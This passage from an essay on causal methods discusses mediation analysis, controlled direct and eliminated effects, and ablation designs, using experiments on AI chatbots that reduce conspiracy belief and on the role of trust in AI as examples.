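A less ambitious approach is to estimate the controlled direct effect, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), which is the treatment's effect when the experiment sets the mediator to the same value m for everybody. Subtracting this from the total effect gives the eliminated effect, the amount that disappears when the mediator is fixed at m. If researchers randomize the treatment and fix the mediator by design, they don't need to assume sequential ignorability.

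The no-facts arm of *Just the Facts* comes close to this design. The treatment is a debunking conversation instead of an unrelated chat. The mediator is the use of facts and reasoned argument about the theory, which stays near zero in this arm. The eliminated effect is therefore the loss from the ablation, roughly 7 points.

An eliminated effect combines an indirect effect with an interaction. Suppose a prompt leaves the number of claims at 10 but raises each claim's effect on belief from 0.3 to 0.6 points. The prompt's total effect is 3 points. If the AI makes no claims at all, the prompt has no effect, so the eliminated effect is also 3 points. None of this effect runs through the number of claims, because the prompt didn't change that number. The result still shows that the prompt needs claims to work, which may be all a developer or regulator wants to know.

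### Testing ingredients instead

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, agree that experiments are a better basis than correlations for studying mediators. But they argue that even experiments face problems peculiar to mediation, and that inference about mediators is far harder than earlier research had suggested. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* proposes implicit-mediation analysis, which does not rely on measuring the mediator. Researchers instead add or remove parts of the treatment and compare the outcomes.

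The ablation and factorial experiments on AI persuasion follow this strategy, so they don't have to estimate b. They explain persuasion in terms of what the AI writes or does, not what happens in the listener's mind.

Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that the debunking conversation lowered belief by an extra 2.1 points (1.1 to 3.2) for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Participants rated their trust before the conversation, so being persuaded could not have raised it. The conversation still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with low trust, so trust seems to help but not to be essential. Raising someone's trust might not make them easier to persuade, though, because trusting people may differ from others in many ways.

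### Why researchers still use mediation analysis

Imai and colleagues accept most of the criticism but still think studying mechanisms is too important to abandon. A trial that shows only that a treatment works, which its critics call a black box, does little to test theories about why it works. Imai and colleagues also point out that most social science relies on untestable assumptions. For example, researchers who study the effects of holding political office can't assign people to office at random, but few would conclude that they should stop studying those effects.

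Mediation analysis also has no good alternative when an experimenter can't set the mediator directly, as with trust. Anything intended to raise trust, such as a friendlier tone or a famous brand, may persuade people in other ways. An analysis that measures trust, states its assumptions and tests how easily a common cause of trust and persuasion would overturn the result is better than a guess.

Mediation analysis can also suggest what to test next with little extra work, since the data usually exist already. Liu and colleagues' result on maximizers led to a prediction specific enough for Hackenburg and colleagues to check with other models and much stronger human persuaders, but it would have been a poor basis for telling developers to make their chatbots sound less certain.
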